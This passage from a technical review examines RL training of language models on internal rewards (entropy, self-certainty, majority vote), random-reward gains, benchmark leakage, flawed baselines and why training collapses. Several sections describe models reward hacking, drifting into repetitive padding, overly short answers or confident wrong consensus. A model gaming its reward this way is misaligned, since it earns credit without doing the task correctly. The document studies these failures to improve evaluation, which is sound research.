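Training for *higher* entropy can also help. Tianle Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* discusses a One-shot RLVR result in which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 27.4% on MATH-500 from an entropy term with no reward for correct answers. Agarwal and colleagues note that this kind of training eventually collapses. If raising and lowering entropy can both produce a large early gain, that gain alone doesn't show that confidence is a good guide to correctness. Both objectives may instead correct the same defects in the untrained model, such as a wrong answer format.

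### Grouping answers by meaning

Majority voting needs final answers that a script can compare, and RLSC's underlying measure counts only identical texts as matching. Neither suits open questions, where a good answer can be worded in many ways. Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO), from *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, sorts the responses to a question into clusters with the same meaning. It aims to lower *semantic entropy*, the entropy of the distribution over meanings instead of words. In the formula given by He and colleagues, a response's reward is its cluster's share of the group.

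Suppose eight responses fall into clusters of four, three and one. The table compares EMPO with a majority reward for the same groups.

| Cluster size | EMPO reward | EMPO advantage | Majority advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.500 | +0.77 | +1.00 |
| 3 | 0.375 | -0.26 | -1.00 |
| 1 | 0.125 | -2.32 | -1.00 |

EMPO penalises the runner-up much less than majority voting does, which helps if the runner-up is correct. The average reward is the sum of the squared cluster shares, which is 0.41 here. RLSC maximises the same quantity, but over exact texts instead of meanings.

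EMPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 33.7% to 51.6% on mathematics benchmarks and Qwen2.5-7B from 32.1% to 50.1% on MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test, so its score doesn't measure the quality of free-form answers. On open questions, EMPO also depends on clustering the responses correctly, since a correct answer gets no credit for agreeing with others if the procedure puts it in a separate cluster. A misconception shared by most responses still earns the highest reward, as in majority voting.

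### Gains and losses over 80 updates

Zhang and colleagues compared their self-certainty runs with runs using two entropy rewards on the same MATH problems. They divided the log-probability of a response by its length, which EM-RL does not do. The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH-500 every 20 updates.

| Model | Reward | Start | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Average entropy | 52.4 | 54.0 | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |
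| | Average log-probability | 52.4 | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Average entropy | 63.6 | 61.9 | 52.4 | collapsed | collapsed |
| | Average log-probability | 63.6 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 49.4 | collapsed |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Average entropy | 58.7 | 72.0 | 74.8 | 72.2 | 70.2 |
| | Average log-probability | 58.7 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Average entropy | 59.1 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 79.8 | 78.8 |
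| | Average log-probability | 59.1 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 61.3 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Average entropy | 53.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 | 70.0 | 67.2 |
| | Average log-probability | 53.2 | 61.9 | 63.7 | 65.5 | 66.5 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that base models improve at first and then decline, while instruction-tuned models gain little or get worse. The two versions of Qwen2.5-3B fit this pattern only loosely. With the entropy reward, the base model gained 1.6 points before collapsing, and the instruction-tuned one declined from the first test onwards. The Qwen3 models gained much more. Zhang and colleagues call them base models, but they probably weren't. Qwen3's base releases have "Base" in their names, and Qwen3-1.7B solved 26.9% of AIME 2025 before this training.

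The decline on instruction-tuned models appears to conflict with RENT, which improved six such models. But most of RENT's gains came on small benchmarks whose questions were also used for training. On GSM8K, which has thousands of training problems and a separate test set, the scores of its Llama and Qwen models changed by about one point or less.

MATH-500 also makes the Qwen3 runs look better than they were. With the entropy reward, Qwen3-4B gained nearly 20 points on MATH-500 but fell from 50.0% to 30.8% on AIME 2025. That fall is only about five problems, but Qwen3-1.7B showed the same pattern. The response length limits may explain it. Zhang and colleagues allowed 3,072 tokens on MATH-500 and 20,480 on AIME. A model that learns to stop sooner gains on a test where its responses were being cut off, but can lose on a harder test where it had room to keep working.

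### Losing the words that lead to a second look

In one example, Zhang and colleagues show Qwen3-1.7B at three stages of training with the entropy reward. The task is to find the remainder of a polynomial division, and the correct answer is $-13x+3$.

1. Before training, the model found the answer and verified it, but kept wondering whether the question wanted another form until it reached the length limit. It never gave a final answer.
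2. After 40 updates, it solved the problem directly and gave the correct answer.
3. After 80 updates, it set up a shorter method correctly, then added $5x+7x-12x-8x-5x$ and got $-5x$ instead of $-13x$. It gave $-5x+3$ as its answer without checking.

Zhang and colleagues explain the change through 14 "transitional words", including "but", "wait", "check", "suppose" and "alternatively". These words often appear where the model could continue in several directions, so they tend to have high entropy. A reward for low entropy therefore discourages them. At first this cuts needless checking, but later it also removes the checks that would have caught mistakes.

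The share of these words also fell during self-certainty training in Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.7% to 0.3%. But the timing doesn't always match the loss of accuracy. In Qwen3-4B, the share was 4.4% after both 20 and 80 updates, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 57.1% to 52.2%. Losing these words could contribute to the drop in accuracy, or both could result from the model becoming too certain. Distinguishing between these explanations would require an experiment that preserved the words during training.

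### Does high initial entropy help?

Zhang and colleagues' experiment with mixtures of a base and an instruction-tuned model suggested that a model needs high initial entropy to benefit from this training. A study by He and colleagues instead linked higher initial entropy to earlier collapse. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B, the base models that collapsed sooner than their fine-tuned relatives, had started with higher entropy. He and colleagues conclude that entropy alone isn't enough to predict how well a model can be trained.

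The two findings could both be true because they measure different things. Zhang and colleagues measured improvement from self-certainty over a short run, whereas He and colleagues measured how long a model lasted with majority voting before it collapsed. A base model that often runs on too long or misses the answer format has high entropy and can easily gain a lot of accuracy by correcting those faults. After that, how long it lasts depends more on whether its confident answers are right. Fine-tuning can lower a model's entropy and improve its answers at the same time, so a fine-tuned model may have less to gain at first but last longer before collapsing.

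The comparison by He and colleagues doesn't isolate the effect of entropy, and neither did the mixtures. In the comparison, the fine-tuned models had also learned from additional data. A cleaner test would change a model's entropy without changing which answers it prefers, for example by adjusting the sampling temperature during training.

### Five rewards side by side

He et al. also compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and DAPO, tuning the settings separately for each. Both entropy rewards were averages over tokens.

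| Reward | What happened during training |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slow decline, with no collapse in one pass through the data |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline, with no collapse in one pass through the data |
| Probability of the response | Responses became too short |
| Average token-level entropy | Repetitive text |
| Average log-probability | Repetitive text |

They suggest that majority voting lasted longer because it scores only the final answer, so no particular wording earns extra reward. For self-certainty, they argue that comparing each prediction with a uniform distribution increases confidence less aggressively than maximising probability directly.

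That ranking may not hold for other models. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, self-certainty outlasted both entropy rewards on Qwen2.5-3B, but the Qwen3-4B model trained with it ended at 52.2% on MATH-500, compared with the 78.8% reached with average entropy. Padding can raise self-certainty too, as the frozen-scorer run with Intuitor showed.

### Why responses become short or repetitive

To calculate how each formula affects length, suppose the model chooses between two tokens at every position and always writes the likelier one. In ordinary text that token has a probability of 0.95, which gives an entropy of 0.199. In repeated text the model can copy what it has just written, so the probability rises to 0.99 and the entropy falls to 0.056.

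| Response | Tokens | Probability | Total entropy | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 100 | 0.0059 | 19.9 | 0.199 |
| Full solution, then 100 repeated tokens | 200 | 0.0022 | 25.5 | 0.127 |
| Brief answer | 20 | 0.36 | 4.0 | 0.199 |

Every extra token multiplies the probability of the response by a number below 1, so the brief answer is about 60 times more probable than the full solution, although the model is equally confident about each token in both. Even a 200-token solution with a probability of 0.97 per token would score lower than the 100-token answer at 0.95. Under GRPO, if one short response in a group of eight is far more probable than the rest, it gets an advantage of about +2.65 and the others get about -0.38 each, whether or not the responses are correct.

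Averaging over tokens removes the penalty for length. The repeated text adds nothing to the solution, but it lowers the average entropy from 0.199 to 0.127 and so raises the reward. The next update makes such padding more likely. The repetition also raises the average log-probability from -0.051 to -0.031, so using that as the reward has the same weakness.

Agarwal and colleagues defined EM-RL's reward as a total over the response's tokens, so padding lowers the reward and EM-RL should favour short responses. Zhao and colleagues saw this preference for short responses when they rewarded total log-probability in their Intuitor experiments. The formulas that He and colleagues attribute to EM-RL use averages instead, so their repetition result doesn't carry over directly to the original method.

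Averaging doesn't guarantee long responses either. A short response also scores well if the model is very confident in each token. When training collapsed in Zhang and colleagues' runs, response length dropped sharply even though their rewards were averages.

He et al. suggest that the geometric mean of the token probabilities would probably reduce the bias towards short answers. But the logarithm of that mean is the average log-probability, one of the two rewards that led to repetition in their test.

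## Random rewards and leaked test questions

Much of the evidence for internal rewards comes from Qwen models tested on MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained some of the same models on rewards with no information about correctness, including coin tosses. Accuracy on these tests rose nearly as much as with gold labels, so a large early gain is weak evidence that an internal reward works. Later studies traced parts of the gains to the update rule, to test questions leaked into the models' pretraining data, and to starting scores that were too low.

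### Training on wrong and random answers

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on a large set of mathematics problems and changed only the reward. The majority reward went to responses that matched the most common answer among 64 the model had generated for each problem before training. For the incorrect reward, they kept only the problems on which the most common answer was wrong and rewarded responses that matched it. The format reward went to any response with something inside the answer box, and the random reward was 1 with probability 0.5. The model solved 49.4% of MATH-500 before training, and the table shows its accuracy after 300 updates.

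| Reward | Points gained | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 29.1 | 78.5% |
| Majority vote | 27.1 | 76.5% |
| Incorrect | 24.1 | 73.5% |
| Random | 21.4 | 70.8% |
| Format only | 13.8 | 63.2% |

The incorrect reward uses only majority-vote labels that are wrong, yet training with it gained only three points less than training with the full set of majority labels. The two runs used different problems, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the correct labels contributed little to the gain.

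The pattern was similar on AIME 2024, where gold rewards added 15.3 points and the random, incorrect and format rewards each added about 10. On AIME 2025, gold rewards clearly did better than the other rewards, which changed scores by between -0.4 and +4.5 points. The AIME 2025 questions are newer than the training data of every model in the study.

Other models benefited much less. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. The two OLMo2 models stayed roughly flat under the random, incorrect and format rewards and gained significantly only with gold labels. The Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse under these rewards. Zhao and colleagues' random-reward control for Intuitor, which severely damaged Qwen2.5-3B, also shows that random rewards don't help every Qwen model.

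Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL on ten models and found that it usually failed outside the Qwen family. This conflicts with Zuo and colleagues' results, in which LLaMA-3.1-8B gained 15 points on MATH-500.

### Reasoning in code

Shao and colleagues think that the uninformative rewards brought out habits the models had acquired in pretraining. Their main example is *code reasoning*, in which the model writes a Python program as part of its solution and then writes down what it expects the program to print. Nothing actually runs the program. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its MATH-500 responses before training. It was right in 60.9% of those responses and in 28.0% of the rest. (One of their tables gives 35.0% for the rest, but only 28.0% fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%.)

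With every reward, the share of responses containing code rose to around 90%. Under the random reward it rose more slowly but reached 95.6%. Under gold rewards it later fell as the model got better at solving problems in plain language. On average across the rewards, 58.3% of the gain came from problems on which the model switched from plain language to code.

Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, benefited from using code less often. It used code in 92.2% of its responses but was right only 39.9% of the time with code, compared with 61.5% without. Problems on which it stopped using code accounted for 93.9% of its gain.

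A test without any training supports this explanation. Shao and colleagues made each response begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 36.8% to 15.2%.

Code can't be the whole explanation, though. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any response containing Python, the format reward no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect reward worked as well as before on MATH-500. They suggest two reasons why wrong labels might help. Many of these labels are close to the right answer, so the reasoning that leads to them is largely sound. A response also needs a readable answer to match any label, so rewarding matches with wrong labels partly rewards correct formatting.

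### How a coin toss can change a model

Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement from random rewards to clipping, the rule that stops an update from moving a token's probability too far. The improvement can't be explained by most of the rewarded responses happening to be correct, because most of the penalised responses are then correct too. GRPO's advantages average zero, so the rewards and penalties cancel on average.

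Suppose $\varepsilon=0.2$ and a token's advantage is equally likely to be +1 or -1. The effect on the token depends on how far its probability has moved since the model generated the rollout.

| Current probability divided by old probability | Advantage +1 | Advantage -1 | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Up | None | Up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Up | Down | None |
| Above 1.2 | None | Down | Down |

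Clipping therefore tends to return a token to its old probability once it has moved by more than 20%. However, a token with a probability above $1/1.2\approx0.83$ can never cross the upper limit, so on average clipping can only raise it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token at 0.85, which would have to reach 1.02. A token at 0.02 crosses the limit at 0.024, and clipping then pushes it back down. This gives likely tokens an advantage over unlikely ones, so random rewards can sharpen a model even though they contain no information.

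To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, either by switching it off in the code or by choosing batch sizes that allowed only one update per batch of rollouts, which keeps the ratio at 1. Random rewards raised accuracy by about 21 points with clipping, but gave no reliable gain in 650 updates without it. Some runs without clipping still improved by chance, and others got worse.

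Work on simpler problems supports this. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues gave a learner two actions that were equally good on average. GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, an older method without clipping, did not. However, *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, with random rewards, tightening the upper clipping limit lowers entropy, while tightening the lower limit raises it.

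Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that clipping explains the gains. They derive a bound on how much the upper limit can change GRPO's objective and conclude that the change is too small to act as a learning signal. They agree that clipping lowers entropy, but argue that lower entropy isn't enough to raise accuracy. They also report that random rewards improved models in the Llama and QwQ families.

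A slight push in a constant direction adds up over hundreds of updates, while random pushes largely cancel out, so the bound alone doesn't settle the question. The gains on Llama are harder to reconcile with Shao and colleagues' results. Shao and colleagues nevertheless made clipping their main explanation in a February 2026 revision, having left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version. *Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review, still considers the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

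### Detecting leaked questions

Wu and colleagues propose that the pretraining data for Qwen models included many of the test questions and their solutions. To check this, they gave each model the first 60% of a question and counted how often it reproduced the remaining 40% word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
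| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. A model could seldom work out these answers by reasoning, because the missing part often contains what the question asks for. Lucky guessing is also an unlikely explanation, because results on the newest tests were near zero. Guessing is easier when less text is missing, and Llama3.1-8B completed 17.8% of MATH-500 questions when given the first 80% of each.

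Leakage is a particular problem for research on internal rewards, because a model that remembers a solution is likely to be both confident and correct. Results on MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024 can therefore overstate how well agreement and confidence predict correctness on new problems.

### Arithmetic that could not have leaked

To test rewards on new problems, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of a given length and tested it on 300 others, once with 5-step problems and once with 10-step ones. The answers often have many decimal places, so an all-or-nothing gold reward would almost never be 1. They gave partial credit instead. For an answer $a$ and a correct value $b$, the reward is

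$$r=1-0.5\min(|a-b|,1)-0.5\min\!\Big(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},1\Big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 50.1 to a problem whose correct value is 50 earns about 0.95.

With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on 5-step problems, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the model learning the answer format. The gains faded on 10-step problems. Rewarding wrong majority answers had much the same effect. An inverted reward, which was high for wrong answers and low for right ones, quickly ruined the model's performance.

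These experiments don't show how ordinary majority voting performs on new problems, because the majority reward used only labels known to be wrong. Voting would also be difficult on this task, since long decimals rarely match exactly.

Wu and colleagues conclude that leakage, rather than mathematical ability, explains why random rewards help Qwen on MATH-500. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that such rewards make the model retrieve stored answers. But the arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in other ways besides leakage. Wu and colleagues give 0.5 as a typical token probability on the 10-step problems, and clipping has little effect at that level. The model may be unsure because long calculations are hard for it. Sharpening would then fail even if the two sets of problems did not differ in leakage.

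Shao and colleagues also have evidence against pure memorisation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate on common benchmark questions when the numbers change, so it must remember at least a method, not only the answer. But the model stops using code when the story in the question changes. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a broader explanation for the field's conflicting results, that they depend on how well a model's existing abilities match the task. The small gains on AIME 2025 fit both this explanation and memorisation, since those questions are both new and difficult.

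### Starting scores that were too low

Leakage could explain how Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned so many answers, but not why it failed to give them before training with random rewards. Part of the reason is how researchers prompted it. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template sharply lowered the accuracy of the Qwen base models, which had not been pretrained with such a template. Without the template, and always choosing the most probable token, the model scored about as well on MATH-500 before training with random rewards as it did afterward, so most of the apparent gain came from adapting to the template.

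Published starting scores for this model vary widely. On MATH-500, Zuo and colleagues reported a starting score of 46.7%, and Vakada and colleagues reported 56.0%. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven widely shared papers with official or standardised measurements. The seven included *Spurious Rewards*, One-shot RLVR and three papers on confidence rewards. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were far too low, and in several, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when measured properly.

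Shao and colleagues measured their gains on MATH-500 from a baseline score of 49.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Chandak and colleagues cite a standardised score of 64.3% for the same model, almost 15 points higher. Two other training papers, Absolute Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo, report 64.8% and 63.6%. With 64.3% as the baseline, Shao and colleagues' gain from gold labels shrinks from 29.1 points to 14.2, and the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 to 6.5. The format reward's gain becomes a loss of 1.1 points.

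Chandak and colleagues also posted their critique on the forum LessWrong as *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*. A reader there objected that a better evaluation might raise the trained model's score by 15 points as well, leaving the gain intact. Chandak and colleagues agreed that someone should rescore both versions of each model, but said that, as far as they knew, the trained models from the criticised papers were not public. The reader concluded that the papers offered too little evidence for their claims, which does not show that the claims were false. Shao and colleagues kept the 21.4-point figure in their 2026 revision, but added that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen without truly improving its capability.

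To separate the two kinds of gain, one can test whether a better prompt, a longer output limit or a more forgiving answer script would produce the same improvement without training. If so, the gain comes from format. The gold-label runs on random arithmetic show a gain beyond format, since the trained model beat the best of 16 earlier attempts.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports an extreme case of improvement without any mathematics to learn from. An OLMo-2 model was trained with random rewards on sequences of random tokens, each preceded by an instruction to solve the problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on its own line. Its accuracy on separate test problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% in 500 updates. The result was very different when the input contained only the random tokens. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The instruction probably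 prompted responses in a useful form, which some of the random updates then reinforced. The lack of improvement in Shao and colleagues' OLMo2 runs therefore doesn't generalize to every OLMo-2 checkpoint and prompt.

Improvements in formatting can still be useful to a developer. Yu and colleagues describe work that deliberately uses correct formatting and response length as rewards. But these improvements don't show whether a model's confidence can replace a gold label.

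### Controls for testing an internal reward

To show that an internal reward improves reasoning, an experiment needs the following controls:

- A random-reward run with the same prompts, clipping and number of updates. Only the improvement beyond this run can come from the information in the internal reward. Several random seeds are necessary because random-reward runs can drift up or down by chance.
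- A format-only run that rewards any response with a readable answer. RENT's experiments included one.
- Models from several families, because a reward that works on Qwen may only be bringing out habits specific to Qwen. OLMo is especially useful because its training data is public, so researchers can search it for test questions.
- Problems newer than the model's training data. AIME 2025 met this condition for Qwen2.5 but may not for models trained since. Generated arithmetic can't leak, but it tests a narrow skill, so it works best alongside new competition problems.
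- A starting score measured under good conditions, with and without the chat template, at the recommended temperature, with enough room to finish and with a few worked examples in the prompt. The trained model needs the same evaluation. Chandak and colleagues also ask researchers to release their trained models and individual responses so that others can rescore them.

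## How the number of training problems affects collapse

TTRL usually raised accuracy on test sets of 30 to 500 questions, while SRT, which uses nearly the same reward, collapsed on 17,398 problems. To test whether the number of problems matters, He and colleagues trained one model on sets of six sizes. It stayed stable on the small sets and collapsed on the large ones. Ding (2026) later proposed in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* that this happens because all problems share the model's parameters and a large set gives the model more time to drift towards giving the same answer to every problem.

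### Six training sets, 600 updates each

He et al. drew random subsets of DAPO and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each with majority voting. Each run had 600 updates of 32 problems, or 19,200 problems counting repeats.

| Problems in the set | Times each problem came up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | about 38 | Reward hacking |
| 2,048 | about 9 | Reward hacking |
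| 8,192 | 2 to 3 | Reward hacking |
| 16,384 | 1 to 2 | Reward hacking |

The three smallest training set sizes were each run with three random seeds. The model never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512. No sizes between 128 and 512 were tested, so the threshold for this model could be anywhere in that range.

The threshold varies with the model and the problems. TTRL raised accuracy on the 500 problems of MATH-500, and SRT stayed stable on the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems. Larger models may collapse with fewer problems. On all of DAPO, Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable much longer than Qwen3-4B-Base, and a 3-billion-parameter OctoThinker model stayed stable about 40 updates longer than the 8-billion-parameter one. He et al. suggest that larger models respond more strongly to noisy pseudo-labels, but they varied the number of problems only for the 1.7B model.

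Keeping the number of updates fixed matters for this comparison. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained for one pass over each of four collections and saw clear reward hacking only on the two largest, which had about 40,000 and 56,000 problems. At 64 problems per update, one pass over the largest collection takes about 875 updates, compared with 125 for the smallest. The longer training could explain the reward hacking just as well as the larger number of problems could.

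### What "stable" means

In the run with 32 problems, the rollouts soon agreed almost completely, and the average gold reward stayed high. The run was stable over 600 updates, in that accuracy didn't fall while agreement rose. This is probably partly because training had nearly stopped. Unanimous groups produce no update, so a run that reaches agreement on all 32 problems has almost nothing left to learn from. With 16,384 problems, training still introduced new problems until update 512.

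He et al. attribute the stability to "localized overfitting". On this view, a model that sees 32 problems hundreds of times memorises their answers without changing how it handles other problems, while a larger set forces changes that affect how it handles all problems. As evidence, they measured the KL divergence from the starting model on the training problems. After 600 updates, it was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

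These distances are weak evidence for the cause of collapse. Collapse itself changes a model a lot, so it could have produced the greater distance with 512 problems. The distance of 0.057 is also larger than it looks. He and colleagues define it for whole responses, but if an answer's share of the rollouts rises from 50% to nearly 100%, the divergence over a whole response must be at least about $\log 2\approx0.69$. The reported value is therefore probably an average per token, which would add up to 57 over a response of 1,000 tokens.

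### Training on a 40-question test

He and colleagues then trained the same model on the 40 questions of AMC 2023, without their answers, and compared this with training on all of DAPO. Both runs used 40 problems per update. On AMC, the majority reward and the gold reward rose and levelled off together. Accuracy improved on AMC and on AIME 2024, which was not in the training set. The DAPO run rose and then fell, as before. He and colleagues conclude that training on a small set of test questions is a safe use of internal rewards, and that this is why so many papers on these rewards report such results.

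### Training on wrong majorities

He and colleagues tested whether a small training set is still safe when the votes are wrong. They sampled 64 responses to each DAPO problem from the untrained model, kept the problems on which the most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes, and trained on 32 of them.

During training, each vote came from eight fresh rollouts, so one or two of the pseudo-labels were right at a few early updates, but none were right after 100 updates. Agreement kept rising, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved and the model did not collapse.

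The model learned wrong answers to its training problems, so learning correct ones can't explain its improvement. It may have learned to finish its responses and put the answer in the expected place, or to use a reasoning style it already knew. Shao and colleagues also found large gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B from wrong labels. Without a format-only or random-reward run for comparison, we can't tell how much the votes contributed.

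The result is also less reassuring for test-time training than He and colleagues suggest. A developer who trains on a test's own questions wants the model to answer those questions correctly, but this model became consistently wrong on its 32 training problems. More rollouts per vote would not have helped because, as Haoyu Wang and colleagues showed, they make a vote steadier but can't correct it when the model's most common answer is wrong. A small training set may protect a model's other abilities, but it doesn't make the votes on that set more accurate.

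### One problem with a gold label

Very small training sets can also be enough when the labels come from outside the model. For the One-shot RLVR experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with gold rewards on one or two problems. They copied the problems to fill a batch of 128 and sampled eight responses to each copy. The table gives accuracy in percent.

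| Training problems | MATH-500 | Average of six mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| 1 | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| 2 | 74.8 | 36.6 |
| 1,209 | 73.6 | 35.9 |

Yiping Wang and colleagues acknowledge that much of this gain comes from correcting the answer format. Chandak and colleagues included this paper in their criticism of starting scores.

Within 100 updates, the model was solving its one training problem nearly every time, but its test accuracy kept rising. With one training problem, average accuracy on the six tests rose another 9.9 points between updates 500 and 2,000. With a different one, the model's responses to the training problem turned into multilingual gibberish mixed with the correct calculation after about 1,400 updates, while its responses to test problems stayed readable and accurate. This supports the idea that the overfitting was limited to the training problem.

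The label for that second problem, 12.8, was slightly wrong. The problem asks for a wind speed equal to the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.70. Before training, 57.8% of the model's responses gave 12.7 and 6.3% gave 12.8, so a majority vote would have picked the more accurate answer. An outside label still has the advantage of staying the same as the model changes, so the model can't earn a gold reward by drifting to some other answer and agreeing with itself.

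Small training sets don't protect against every kind of reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models on the verdicts of an AI judge and repeated the experiment with a random 20% of the data. With the smaller set, the training reward rose faster and accuracy on separate problems was worse.

### How voting changes the answer to a single problem

Ding explains the effect of dataset size without relying on overfitting. The theory starts with one problem that has two possible answers, A and B. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers A, and let $z=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the *logit* of $p$. The logit is zero when both answers are equally likely, positive when A is more likely and negative when B is more likely, and its absolute value measures the model's confidence.

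The model writes three rollouts, and each one that matches the majority answer earns a reward of 1. Under REINFORCE, a rewarded answer of A raises $z$ in proportion to $1-p$, and a rewarded answer of B lowers it in proportion to $p$. The table shows the average over the three rollouts.

| Rollouts answering A | Probability | Change in $z$ (times the step size) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $p^3$ | $1-p$ |
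| 2 | $3p^2(1-p)$ | $\tfrac23(1-p)$ |
| 1 | $3p(1-p)^2$ | $-\tfrac23 p$ |
| 0 | $(1-p)^3$ | $-p$ |

Multiplying each change by its probability and adding them up gives the average change, or *drift*. The two middle rows cancel, which leaves

$$F(z)=p^3(1-p)-p(1-p)^3=p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

GRPO learns nothing from unanimous groups, but with three rollouts its drift is the same formula multiplied by $\sqrt2$.

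The drift always points towards the answer that the model already prefers, as in He and colleagues' sharpening theorem. By itself, this can't explain why a collapsed model gives the same answer to every problem. For that, Ding looks at how the drift responds to a small push towards A, which depends on its slope:

$$F'(z)=p(1-p)\big[6p(1-p)-1\big].$$

The slope is positive when $p$ is between about 0.21 and 0.79, which means $z$ is between -1.317 and 1.317. Within this unstable range, a small push towards A adds to the drift towards A (or weakens the drift towards B), so the push grows. Outside the range, a small push shrinks.

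### The critical number of problems

Now suppose that there are $N$ problems. The model leans towards A on half of them and towards B on the other half, with the same initial confidence $a_0$. Problem $i$ has the logit

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v.$$

The parameter $u_i$ affects only problem $i$, while $v$ moves the answers to all problems in the same direction. In a language model, $v$ could be a preference for a particular number or for short answers. The coupling $\lambda$ sets how strongly each problem depends on $v$.

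With step size $\eta$ and randomly chosen batches, the logits change on average by

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle,$$

where $t$ counts updates and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average drift over all problems. The first term is the problem's own sharpening. It slows down as $N$ grows, because each problem comes up in fewer batches. The second term comes from $v$, which changes with every problem in every batch, so it doesn't slow down.

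At first, the problems leaning towards A and B cancel out and $\langle F\rangle$ is zero. Random sampling then moves all the logits by a small common shift $w$. If the problems are now at $a+w$ and $-a+w$, the average drift is

$$\langle F\rangle=\tfrac12\big[F(a+w)-F(a-w)\big]\approx F'(a)\,w.$$

For large $N$, the shift and the confidence therefore grow at the rates

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\eta\lambda^2F'(a)\,w,\qquad \frac{da}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{N}F(a).$$

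Dividing the first by the second removes time:

$$\frac{d\log w}{da}=\lambda^2N\,\frac{F'(a)}{F(a)}.$$

The shift grows until the confidence reaches 1.317, where the drift is $F^*\approx0.096$. Integrating from $a_0$ to that point shows that the shift grows by a factor of $e^{\Lambda}$, with

$$\Lambda=\lambda^2N\,G,\qquad G=\log\frac{F^*}{F(a_0)}.$$

If the shift starts at $\delta$, it becomes large enough to reverse the answers of half the problems when $\delta e^{\Lambda}$ is about 1. The critical number of problems is then

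$$N_c\approx\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,G}.$$

Take an initial confidence of 0.5, which means that the model gives its preferred answer 62% of the time. The drift is $0.235\times0.245\approx0.0576$, so $G=\log(0.0962/0.0576)\approx0.514$. With a coupling of 0.2 and seed noise $\delta=0.01$,

$$N_c\approx\frac{4.605}{0.04\times0.514}\approx224.$$

This is between the 128 problems that were safe in He and colleagues' experiment and the 512 that were not, but it doesn't confirm the theory. The values are illustrative, and Ding did not measure them in a language model. Other values give very different results:

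| Initial confidence | Share of preferred answer | Coupling | Seed noise | Critical number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.2 | 0.01 | 224 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.2 | 0.001 | 336 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 896 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.2 | 0.01 | 85 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.2 | 0.01 | about 2,000 |
| Above 1.317 | Above 79% | Any | Small | No collapse |

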